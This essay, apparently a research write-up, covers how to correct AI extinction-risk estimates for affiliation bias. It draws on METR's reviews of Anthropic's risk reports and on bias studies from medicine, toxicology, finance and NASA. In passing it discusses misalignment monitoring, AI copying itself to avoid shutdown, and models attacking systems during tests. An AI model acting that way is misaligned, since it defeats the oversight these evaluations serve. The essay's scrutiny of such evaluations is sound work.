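Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. If a lab had proved to the skeptics that such AI was certain, and their other views had stayed the same, their 0.12% estimate would have risen only to about 0.13%.

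The worried group and the skeptics disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Lab staff have special evidence about at most the first two. On timing, the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

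The groups' estimates were much closer for the long run. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%. Many of the skeptics found their own figures worryingly high, but a policymaker who saw only the estimates for 2100 might conclude that they thought AI harmless.

The institute traced part of the dispute to differences in general outlook. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and worried participants from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

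On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the study explained this by saying that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another reader thought this explanation was probably right, but still took the skeptics' refusal to change their estimates as strong evidence that the worried group's arguments were weak. This reader wrote that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while safety researchers would have to give up the belief that their work might save humanity. The point about incentives is fair, but superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of matching Olympiad gold medallists by 2025, so their failure to be persuaded about AI isn't a reliable sign that the arguments were bad.

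The skeptics said that seeing AI systems actually do dangerous things would change their minds. One of the best test questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap on average. Still, lab staff would probably be the first to see such behavior, so their evidence might persuade skeptics who were not persuaded by their opinions.

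### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's conclusion

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, after calling the same risk very low in February. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. It had also removed some of the evidence from the only version most outsiders could read.

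METR's staff read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

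A user who dismissed Anthropic's conclusion because of its financial interests would have rejected something that a critical outsider also believed. Accepting Anthropic's reasons as well would have been a different mistake. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because models are weak, it will rise as they get stronger. Users should therefore judge an insider's conclusion separately from the reasons for it, and ask how long the conclusion would hold under each set of reasons.

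Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. The possibility of a veto might still have made them more cautious, although the criticisms they published suggest that it didn't restrain them much.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May 2026 on a different part of Anthropic's previous report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

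Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidently, people who work with a model every day can't always say accurately how much difference it makes.

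### Whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Outsiders struggle to judge claims like Hubinger's that AI self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating how much AI was accelerating research at the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance.

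This broadly supports Hubinger's account of rapid progress, but leaves a lot of doubt. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

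In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

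The difference mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when automated research calls for more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both here and in the monitoring case, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. These examples are a reason to ask what an insider's published evidence leaves out, although two examples from one company don't establish a rule.

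### How far an outside reviewer can stand in for the public

Readers can't check most of the findings in METR's November assessment because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR, so METR's own affiliations become relevant.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. If the two organisations share friends and assumptions, METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence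 than an outsider's would be. Its criticisms are harder to dismiss, because friendship would have pushed it towards praise.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, from October 2026, six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. They also received company computers and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. They will know more, but will also spend more time among the people they are assessing.

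Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. She points out that those scientists would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Evaluators can't publish everything without exposing trade secrets, but the more evidence they publish, the less of an estimate a user has to accept on the word of people at a lab or people the lab let in.

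## Estimating the size of the bias from fields that have measured it

Nobody can yet score AI risk estimates for accuracy, but researchers in medicine, finance and the study of chemical and nuclear risks have measured how far people's judgments differ with their affiliations. Experts usually lean towards their own interests, mostly by a modest amount. For example, guidelines, reviews and similar papers recommend a drug or device about a quarter more often when their authors have financial conflicts of interest. These findings give a sense of how large an affiliation bias in AI could be, but not of its direction.

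### How often sponsored research favors the sponsor

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. These figures are ratios (relative risks), so if 50 of every 100 other studies reached favorable conclusions, 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

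Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a result are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it, so a share of 50% gives odds of 1 and 80% gives odds of 4. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, and it can be large even when the shares are close. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials that industry funded alone with trials it funded jointly with others. The results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials in the first group (92%) and 85 of the 106 in the second (80%). The odds ratio is 2.9, but the relative risk is only 1.15.

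The most dramatic number in this literature is probably an odds ratio that people have read as a relative risk. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. A relative risk of 88 would mean that at most one in 88 of the other reviews reached that conclusion. An odds ratio of 88 would arise if, say, 90% of the affiliated reviews and 9.3% of the others found no harm, which is a relative risk of just under ten.

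Even a relative risk of ten is far larger than anything in Cochrane's review. Tobacco companies had an overwhelming interest in one answer, and the reviewers had a lot of freedom, since very few of them searched the evidence systematically. But the figure doesn't show how many authors changed their views for money, because companies could produce the same result by hiring people who already doubted the danger.

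In Cochrane's review, results and conclusions agreed only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. If they agree in 90% of independent studies, they agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. This helps a little to separate selection from incentives, because if companies simply sponsored studies of better drugs, their results would be more favorable, but their conclusions should still follow from the results as often as in other studies. Standard checks of a study's methods would not have revealed the problem, because sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment).

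Companies can also influence a trial by controlling its data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, looked at 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without involving the sponsor or a contractor. A p(doom) isn't based on a dataset like this that an employer could control, though a lab does control the internal test results its staff may rely on.

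### Opinion pieces and expert panels

A risk estimate is more like an opinion piece than a clinical trial, because one person weighs mixed evidence without a fixed method. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) compared documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest with documents whose authors had none. The table shows how many times as often the first group recommended a drug or device.

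| Type of document | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 457 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 284 |
| All four types | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1,456 |

The confidence interval for opinion pieces (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from slightly below 1 to more than 7. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, so the true effect could be very large or absent. The gap between opinion pieces and guidelines could also be due to chance. If the two had the same true relative risk, a gap this large would appear about one time in five.

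There are still good reasons to expect a larger effect in opinion pieces. A guideline panel has to agree on its wording, and members without a conflict can object, whereas an editorial writer can say almost anything. CU Anschutz's *Association between conflicts of interest and favorable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020) advises doctors to avoid opinion pieces by conflicted authors and to rely mainly on guidelines with rigorous methods and clear conflict-of-interest policies. If the same holds for AI, a p(doom) given on a podcast deserves more suspicion than a panel's estimate, even when the panel includes people from labs and campaign groups.

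None of these figures measures the effect of money alone. In 15 of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, the documents could have differed in other ways, such as by discussing different drugs for different patients. Drug makers may also invite doctors who already think highly of their drugs to consult. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* says it is uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations, and notes that the interval for guidelines includes no effect.

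Professional interests could matter as much as financial ones. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, which radiologists carry out, but this estimate is based on only 12 guidelines and has a confidence interval of 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists may favor screening because it brings them work, because they know more about it, or because people who believe in imaging become radiologists. The same three explanations could apply to the risk estimates of someone who has built a career in AI safety, even if they own no shares.

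### Scientists who judge the same risk for different employers

Toxicologists face a problem closer to that of AI forecasters, because they must infer danger to people from indirect evidence, usually animal tests. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed 312 in Britain.

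All three surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed:

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities runs in the same direction in all three countries, but it is 27 percentage points in the American survey, 16 in the Canadian and 10 in the British. The American survey alone would therefore suggest an effect nearly three times as large as the one in the British survey, which had the largest sample.

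The Canadian and British surveys also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning cancer. In Canada, 68% of toxicologists in industry and 72% in universities agreed. In Britain, 52% in industry and 37% in universities agreed. Industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, except when a test found something that would be bad for a chemical company.

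This looks like motivated reasoning, and it would be hard to explain if industry had simply recruited people who distrust animal tests. But some of the drop in industry may reflect ordinary scientific doubt, because government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, were also less convinced by the cancer statement. In Britain, their agreement fell from 50% to 35%, while agreement among industry toxicologists fell from 52% to 30%. Most British toxicologists thought that animal studies overestimate cancer risks to humans, partly because the animals receive such high doses.

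AI researchers could borrow this design by asking staff at labs, universities and safety groups how much they trust a certain kind of model test, then telling a random half that the test had found dangerous behavior and the other half that it had found none. If lab staff trusted the test less after a bad result, or safety researchers trusted it less after a good one, that would be evidence of bias, even if no one knew the true level of risk.

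Employers also differ in whom they hire. In the British survey, women made up 38% of university respondents but only 23% of industry respondents, and women generally gave higher estimates of risk. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept the cancer evidence, the different mix of men and women would explain about 3 points of the 10-point gap between universities and industry. Toxicologists in industry also did more product testing and less research. Both Slovic papers warn that the causes of the gap have not been separated.

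Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, found a similar pattern among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. The difference remained within fields of research, so it wasn't only because universities employ more life scientists, who were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

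Federal and state employees were on opposite sides in that survey, so the division was not between business and everyone else. Federal facilities produced nuclear waste that the states had to live with. An analyst who grouped all government scientists together would have missed this difference, and one who put an AI safety institute in the same category as a ministry promoting the AI industry would be making the same mistake.

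In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, an earlier report on what appears to be the same group of scientists, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues put the same questions to members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and to members of business associations in Colorado and New Mexico. Among the Sierra Club members, 71% said that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 37% of the business members and 28% of the scientists. Selection and expertise probably explain most of the difference between the Sierra Club and the scientists, because people join an environmental group when they are already worried and need no scientific training to do so. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, paid for the survey, so the sponsor also had an interest in the subject.

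These surveys show that experts' views differ by employer even on hazards they can study directly. The gaps could be larger for extinction from AI, where there is little firm evidence to constrain estimates. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgments most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

### Stock analysts, whose advice investors can check

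A gap between two groups doesn't show which group is wrong. In finance, we can find out whose advice was better by checking it against later share prices. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale. Soon afterwards, the bank's own analysts may advise investors to buy the shares. They have a motive to praise their bank's client, but they have also studied the company more closely than anyone else.

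Michaely and Womack tested these two possibilities in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*. Among 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, they found 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 of them from the lead underwriter. Over the following year, the shares that underwriters recommended lagged behind companies of similar size by 5.3% on average, while those that other analysts recommended beat such companies by 13.1%. If inside knowledge mattered most, the underwriters' picks should have done better than the other analysts' picks.

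The difference of 18 percentage points is imprecise, and anything from about 3 to 34 would fit the data. It also overstates how badly the typical recommendation did. Of the shares that underwriters recommended, 41% beat similar companies over the year, compared with 51% of the shares that others recommended. Knowing only who made a recommendation would have helped an investor slightly in guessing how one share would do.

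Michaely and Womack compared how each of 14 large banks' share recommendations performed when the bank had underwritten the shares and when another bank had. For 12 of the banks, the recommended shares did better when another bank had been the underwriter. The bank's general skill and optimism are the same on both sides of this comparison, so the gap is not simply due to underwriters being worse at analysis. This makes it stronger evidence than any survey that compares different people.

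Comparing each bank with itself can't separate incentives from selection. A company may choose the bank that values it most highly, so the underwriter's analysts could sincerely overrate it before they have any reason to please it. The analysts may also become attached to an opinion they formed while preparing the sale. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals which explanation they believed, and 23 chose deliberate bias over honest overvaluation, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had some reason to prefer the kinder explanation. These answers show what people in the business suspected, but they might have picked up the suspicion from the financial press.

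Investors seem to have partly discounted the underwriters' advice. Prices rose by 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% around anyone else's, though chance could account for that difference. If they did discount the advice, they didn't discount it enough, because the shares recommended by underwriters kept falling further behind the others for a year.

The comparison may understate the bias, because the other analysts had conflicts of interest too. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank may want to win business from a company that isn't yet its client. An academic who hopes for a job or a grant from an AI lab has a similar conflict, so treating academics as a neutral baseline could hide part of the labs' influence.

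*Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicted analysts' praise credibly conveyed good inside information that companies could not easily publish because of the legal risk. That may have been true of some companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the poor returns in Michaely and Womack's sample. The evidence on earnings forecasts is more mixed. Michaely and Womack cite one study that found underwriters' analysts more optimistic than others but equally accurate on average, and a later one that found their forecasts significantly too high.

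The important result for AI is that the underwriters' analysts gave worse advice despite knowing more about the companies through their privileged access. They did so even though investors would see the outcome within months and an analyst's pay depended partly on a reputation for accuracy. An AI researcher's extinction estimate has no such check, whether the researcher works for a lab or for one of its critics.

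### A thousandfold gap inside one organisation

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and he wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers.

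Feynman pointed out that if the managers' odds of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was roughly right, while the managers' was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

Engineers and managers had the same employer, so adjusting every NASA estimate in the same way would have left the thousandfold gap between them unchanged. Their jobs differed in both knowledge and incentives. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed their figures because they communicated so badly with the engineers. His evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. It also comes from a single failure, remembered because the managers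 were so wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much engineers' and managers' estimates usually differ.

Anyone using AI risk estimates should still ask what the expert does at the lab. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior, an executive who has to raise money and a lawyer who edits the risk report may see different evidence and face different pressures. But the NASA pattern may not hold at AI developers. Marks reported that more senior people there tended to be more worried, the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA.

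### What carries over to AI

The relative risks reported in medicine compare how often conflicted and unconflicted authors reach favorable verdicts. The same bias can change many verdicts or few, depending on where people draw the line for a favorable one, so a relative risk can't be used to scale a probability estimate. Conflicted authors recommend drugs 1.26 times as often, but that doesn't justify dividing a lab employee's 10% estimate of AI risk by 1.26 to get 7.9%.

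Suppose ten researchers put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, and a bias then leads all of them to halve their figures. If they are asked whether the risk is at least 5%, the number who say yes drops from six to one. If they are asked whether it is at least 1%, the same bias lowers the number only from ten to nine.

A better way to compare fields is to ask how often a random member of one group would be more worried than a random member of another. A figure of 50% means no difference. The figures below assume that opinions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The two AI figures come from Field's survey.

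| First group | Second group | How often the person from the first group is more worried |
|---|---|---|
| US university toxicologists | US industry toxicologists | 70% |
| Canadian university toxicologists | Canadian industry toxicologists | 61% |
| British university toxicologists | British industry toxicologists | 57% |
| Sierra Club members | Scientists, on transporting nuclear waste | 79% |
| AI academics | AI industry staff | 57% |
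| AI safety researchers | AI academics | 84% |

The gap between academics and industry staff in AI is about as large as the smallest one among toxicologists, and it may be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and academics is closer in size to the one between Sierra Club campaigners and scientists. That comparison is partly unfair to safety researchers, who are experts in their subject, while most Sierra Club members are not experts in nuclear waste. But it suggests that a user who worries only about company money is looking for bias where the measured gaps are smallest.

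All these percentages are differences between groups, and knowledge and selection contribute to them as well as distortion. So the gap is a sensible upper limit on a correction only if the comparison group is unbiased, and Agrawal and Chen's point about analysts shows how easily that assumption can fail.

The biggest obstacle to applying these fields' results to AI is that the direction of the bias is unclear. A drug company wants its drug to look good, and a bank wants its client's shares to rise, so researchers knew which direction of bias to expect. With AI labs they don't, because talk of extinction might frighten investors or impress them. If a user thinks there is a 60% chance that working at a lab lowers an estimate and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the two possibilities mostly cancel out. The user's best guess is then a net lowering one fifth as large as the full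 effect. For a campaign group, the same user might be 90% sure that selection raises the estimate, and would then expect a net increase four fifths as large as the full effect.

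## Calculating the correction

Once a user has chosen the direction and size of each group's bias, simple arithmetic gives a corrected estimate. But the result depends heavily on whose estimates the user discounts. With the same three estimates, leaving out one group instead of another can change the combined risk from 3% to 10%.

### A model in log-odds

The model treats each expert's answer, expressed in log-odds, as a sum:

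stated estimate = truth + group bias + individual noise

Group bias is the error shared by everyone with the same kind of employer. Individual noise is any other error in one person's answer. "Truth" needs a definition because the estimates are probabilities, but humanity will either die out or survive. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) presents a similar model for forecasts of political events, in which the equivalent of the truth is the log-odds of the event given all the information available at the time.

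Adding 0.5 to an estimate's log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. This raises 2% to 3.3%, 5% to 8% and 50% to 62%.

Nobody knows a group's bias exactly, so the user needs a best guess and a measure of how wrong the guess could be. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* does this for medical trials by giving each suspect trial's bias an average and a variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread.) The correction subtracts the best guess:

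corrected estimate = stated estimate − expected group bias

The corrected estimate can still be wrong because of noise and because the guess was off. If these two errors are unrelated, their variances add up. The combined answer is most accurate when each estimate counts in inverse proportion to that total:

weight = 1 / (noise variance + bias variance)

For example, if two corrected estimates have total variances of 1 and 4, they should get 80% and 20% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better estimate alone.

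These weights are for experts from different groups. When several experts share an employer, their noise averages out but their shared bias does not. The average of n members has this variance:

bias variance + noise variance / n

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten members of the group are then worth about 3.6 experts who each come from a different group. A hundred members are worth 4.8, and no number of members is worth more than five.

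In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used a model of this form to reanalyse eight studies of a treatment given in pregnancy. Adjusting for bias moved the combined result by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, making the range of plausible values about 1.7 times as wide. In that case, allowing for uncertainty about the biases changed the result more than correcting for them did.

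### An illustrative panel

Suppose the average estimate of extinction risk is 2% among lab employees, 5% among academics and 20% among advocates. These numbers are invented. The table shows the combined estimate, averaged in log-odds, after different adjustments.

| Adjustment | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 6.1% |
| Drop the lab | 10.3% |
| Give the lab half weight | 7.5% |
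| Raise the lab's estimate by 0.5 | 7.1% |
| Drop the advocates | 3.2% |
| Give the advocates half weight | 4.7% |
| Lower the advocates' estimate by 0.5 | 5.2% |
| Give both half weight | 5.8% |
| Raise the lab's and lower the advocates' by 0.5 | 6.1% |

Discounting one group's estimates moves the combined estimate away from that group's view, while discounting both groups equally leaves it at about 6%. A user who worries only about bias from company money will therefore get a higher risk than one who worries only about bias from alarmist charities, even if both calculate correctly.

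Dropping a group is a larger correction than it looks. Leaving out the lab gives the same result as raising its estimate from 2% to 10.3%, which multiplies its odds by 5.6. Few people who would exclude lab staff from a panel would defend a correction that large.

A shift of 0.5 is at least plausible. If opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, a random member of one group would be more worried than a random member of the other group 59% of the time. This gap is between those measured among British and Canadian toxicologists.

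Weights chosen by judgment are common in medicine too. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a scheme that weights studies only by their design, giving randomized trials 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and reports on a series of cases 0.2. Turner and colleagues consider weighting by quality scores inadequate, partly because it ignores the direction of the bias. In the table, halving the lab's weight raises the answer even for a user who thinks working at a lab makes people exaggerate.

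### The estimates can't reveal the bias

Under this model, the survey answers alone are not enough to work out each group's bias. If the truth were higher by 1 and every group's bias lower by 1, the experts would give exactly the same answers. The survey shows how far apart the groups are, but not which group is closest to the truth.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues faced a version of this problem. In their model, each group's bias multiplies the true log-odds, so its forecasts can be overconfident (too close to 0% or 100%) or underconfident. Doubling every group's bias and halving the true log-odds would produce the same forecasts. To solve this, they chose one group as a reference point and measured the others against it. They also had 166 political questions with known outcomes, so they could check how well their method worked.

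Someone using extinction estimates can't check whether they chose the right reference group, and the calculation returns the estimate of whichever group they had already decided to trust. If academics are the reference in the illustrative panel, the lab's bias is −0.95, the advocates' bias is +1.56, and the corrected answer is 5%. The answer is 2% if the lab is the reference and 20% if the advocates are.

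Surveying more people would not solve this, because it would only measure the same gaps more precisely. Including more kinds of employer would help a little by showing how much groups tend to differ. Villner and Bottai point out that there are usually only a handful of groups, so analysts' starting assumptions strongly affect the result.

### When selection is the only cause

Selection effects alone can produce large gaps between groups. Suppose AI researchers start with risk estimates centred on 5%, following a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5. The less worried half join labs and the more worried half join safety groups. Each half's average is 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, or about 1.2 in log-odds, so the lab staff's average corresponds to 1.6% and the safety staff's to 15%.

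The safety groups' figure is more than nine times the labs', though nobody has lied or changed their mind. Averaging the two figures in log-odds gives 5% again, because the errors are equal and opposite.

The errors differ in size if the groups draw on different shares of the population. Suppose only the most worried tenth join safety groups. The safety staff's average is then about 42%, and everyone else's is 3.8%. An aggregator who gave the two groups equal weight would get about 14%, almost three times the original 5%.

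The aggregator could recover the 5% without shifting either group's estimate by giving safety staff a tenth of the weight, because they make up a tenth of the population. Villner and Bottai report that, in general, opposite biases cancel only if their sizes correspond to the weights. Here, the safety staff's bias is nine times as large as everyone else's, so their weight needs to be one ninth of everyone else's.

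This correction restores what the whole population believed before anyone chose a job. But if the worried tenth had moved because they had studied the problem longer, it would discard what they had learned. The same applies to forecasters who leave for safety work.

### When nobody knows the direction

Users often suspect a bias without knowing its direction. Suppose a lab researcher puts the risk at 10%, and the noise in such estimates has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. With no bias, the user could be 95% confident that the true risk lies between 1.5% and 44%. Now suppose the user thinks the lab's influence is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, also with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The central estimate stays at 10% because the expected bias is zero, but the total variance doubles. This halves the estimate's weight and widens the range to between 0.7% and 64%.

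Halving the weight on the researcher's estimate matters only if the user combines it with something else, such as their own view. A user who starts at 1%, with a variance of 1, would combine that with the researcher's 10% to get 3.2% if they suspected no bias, or 2.2% if they suspected a bias of unknown direction. For a user who started above 10%, suspecting such a bias would raise the combined estimate, because their own view would count for more.

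A wider range can also raise the probability a decision-maker should use, even when the central estimate doesn't move. Someone who needs a single probability should average over the whole range. In the example without the user's own view, that average is about 13% before allowing for bias and about 16% afterwards. It rises because a 10% estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. A funder who treats an uncertain 10% as exactly 10% would undervalue work on the problem.

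Usually the user has some idea of the direction. In the earlier example, the user is 60% sure that a lab lowers estimates and 90% sure that a campaign group raises them. If the full effect is 0.5 in either direction, the expected biases are −0.1 and 0.4. Correcting for them raises the lab's illustrative estimate from 2% to 2.2% and lowers the campaign group's from 20% to 14%. With equal weights, the combined estimate falls from 6.1% to 5.5%.

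### When a biased insider deserves more weight

Inside knowledge should make an expert's estimates less noisy, and this can outweigh a bias. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for an insider and 1 for an outsider. The insider also has a group bias that the user can guess only to within a standard deviation of 0.6. The insider's total variance is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, compared with 1 for an outsider who has no bias. The insider should therefore get about 1.6 times the outsider's weight.

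The comparison between insiders and outsiders depends on how many people are consulted, because averaging reduces only noise. The average of three outsiders has a variance of 0.33, and the average of three insiders 0.44. With ten on each side, the variances are 0.10 and 0.39. A user who can consult only one person would do better with an insider, but a large panel of outsiders would be more accurate than a large panel of insiders.

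That conclusion assumes that outsiders make no shared errors. Outsiders who all lack the same information tend to be wrong in the same direction, as they would have been in spring 2026 if asked how often models attack real systems during tests. If their shared error has a standard deviation of 0.8, the variance of their average cannot fall below 0.64, and the insiders are more accurate at any panel size. The model therefore needs a term for bias from missing information as well as one for bias from financial interests.

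### Averaging probabilities instead

Averaging in log-odds gives very low estimates a lot of influence. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the log-odds average is 3.2%, while the plain average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.0001% instead, the plain average falls only to 5%, but the log-odds average falls to about 0.03%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. That average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which, since half of 10% plus half of 1% is 5.5%. The log-odds average suits the model above, in which every expert sees the same truth with some error. In the illustrative panel, the plain average is 9%. It rises to 12.5% without the lab and falls to 3.5% without the advocates, so one-sided discounting has a large effect with either method.

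Both kinds of average can go wrong when experts have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. Two-thirds is the right combined answer if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, there have been two heads and the right answer is three-quarters.

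Forecast aggregators often allow for this by extremizing, which means moving the average further from 50%. Multiplying the illustrative panel's average log-odds by 1.5 would turn 6.1% into 1.6%. For extinction, this could move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both started at 1%, and separate evidence then raised each of them to 5%. Combining their evidence gives about 22%, but extremizing their average gives less than 5%. Before extremizing, a user needs to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence overlaps.

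### Methods that rely on less guesswork

Several established methods avoid guessing a bias for each employer, but the more powerful ones need data that AI risk can't yet supply.

| Method | What it needs | Does AI risk supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | About 20 questions similar to the real one, with answers the experts don't know | Partly for AI progress, not for extinction |
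| Bias-information-noise model | About 100 yes/no questions with known outcomes, answered by both groups | Not yet |
| Median or trimmed mean | Only the estimates | Yes, but it doesn't remove a group's bias |

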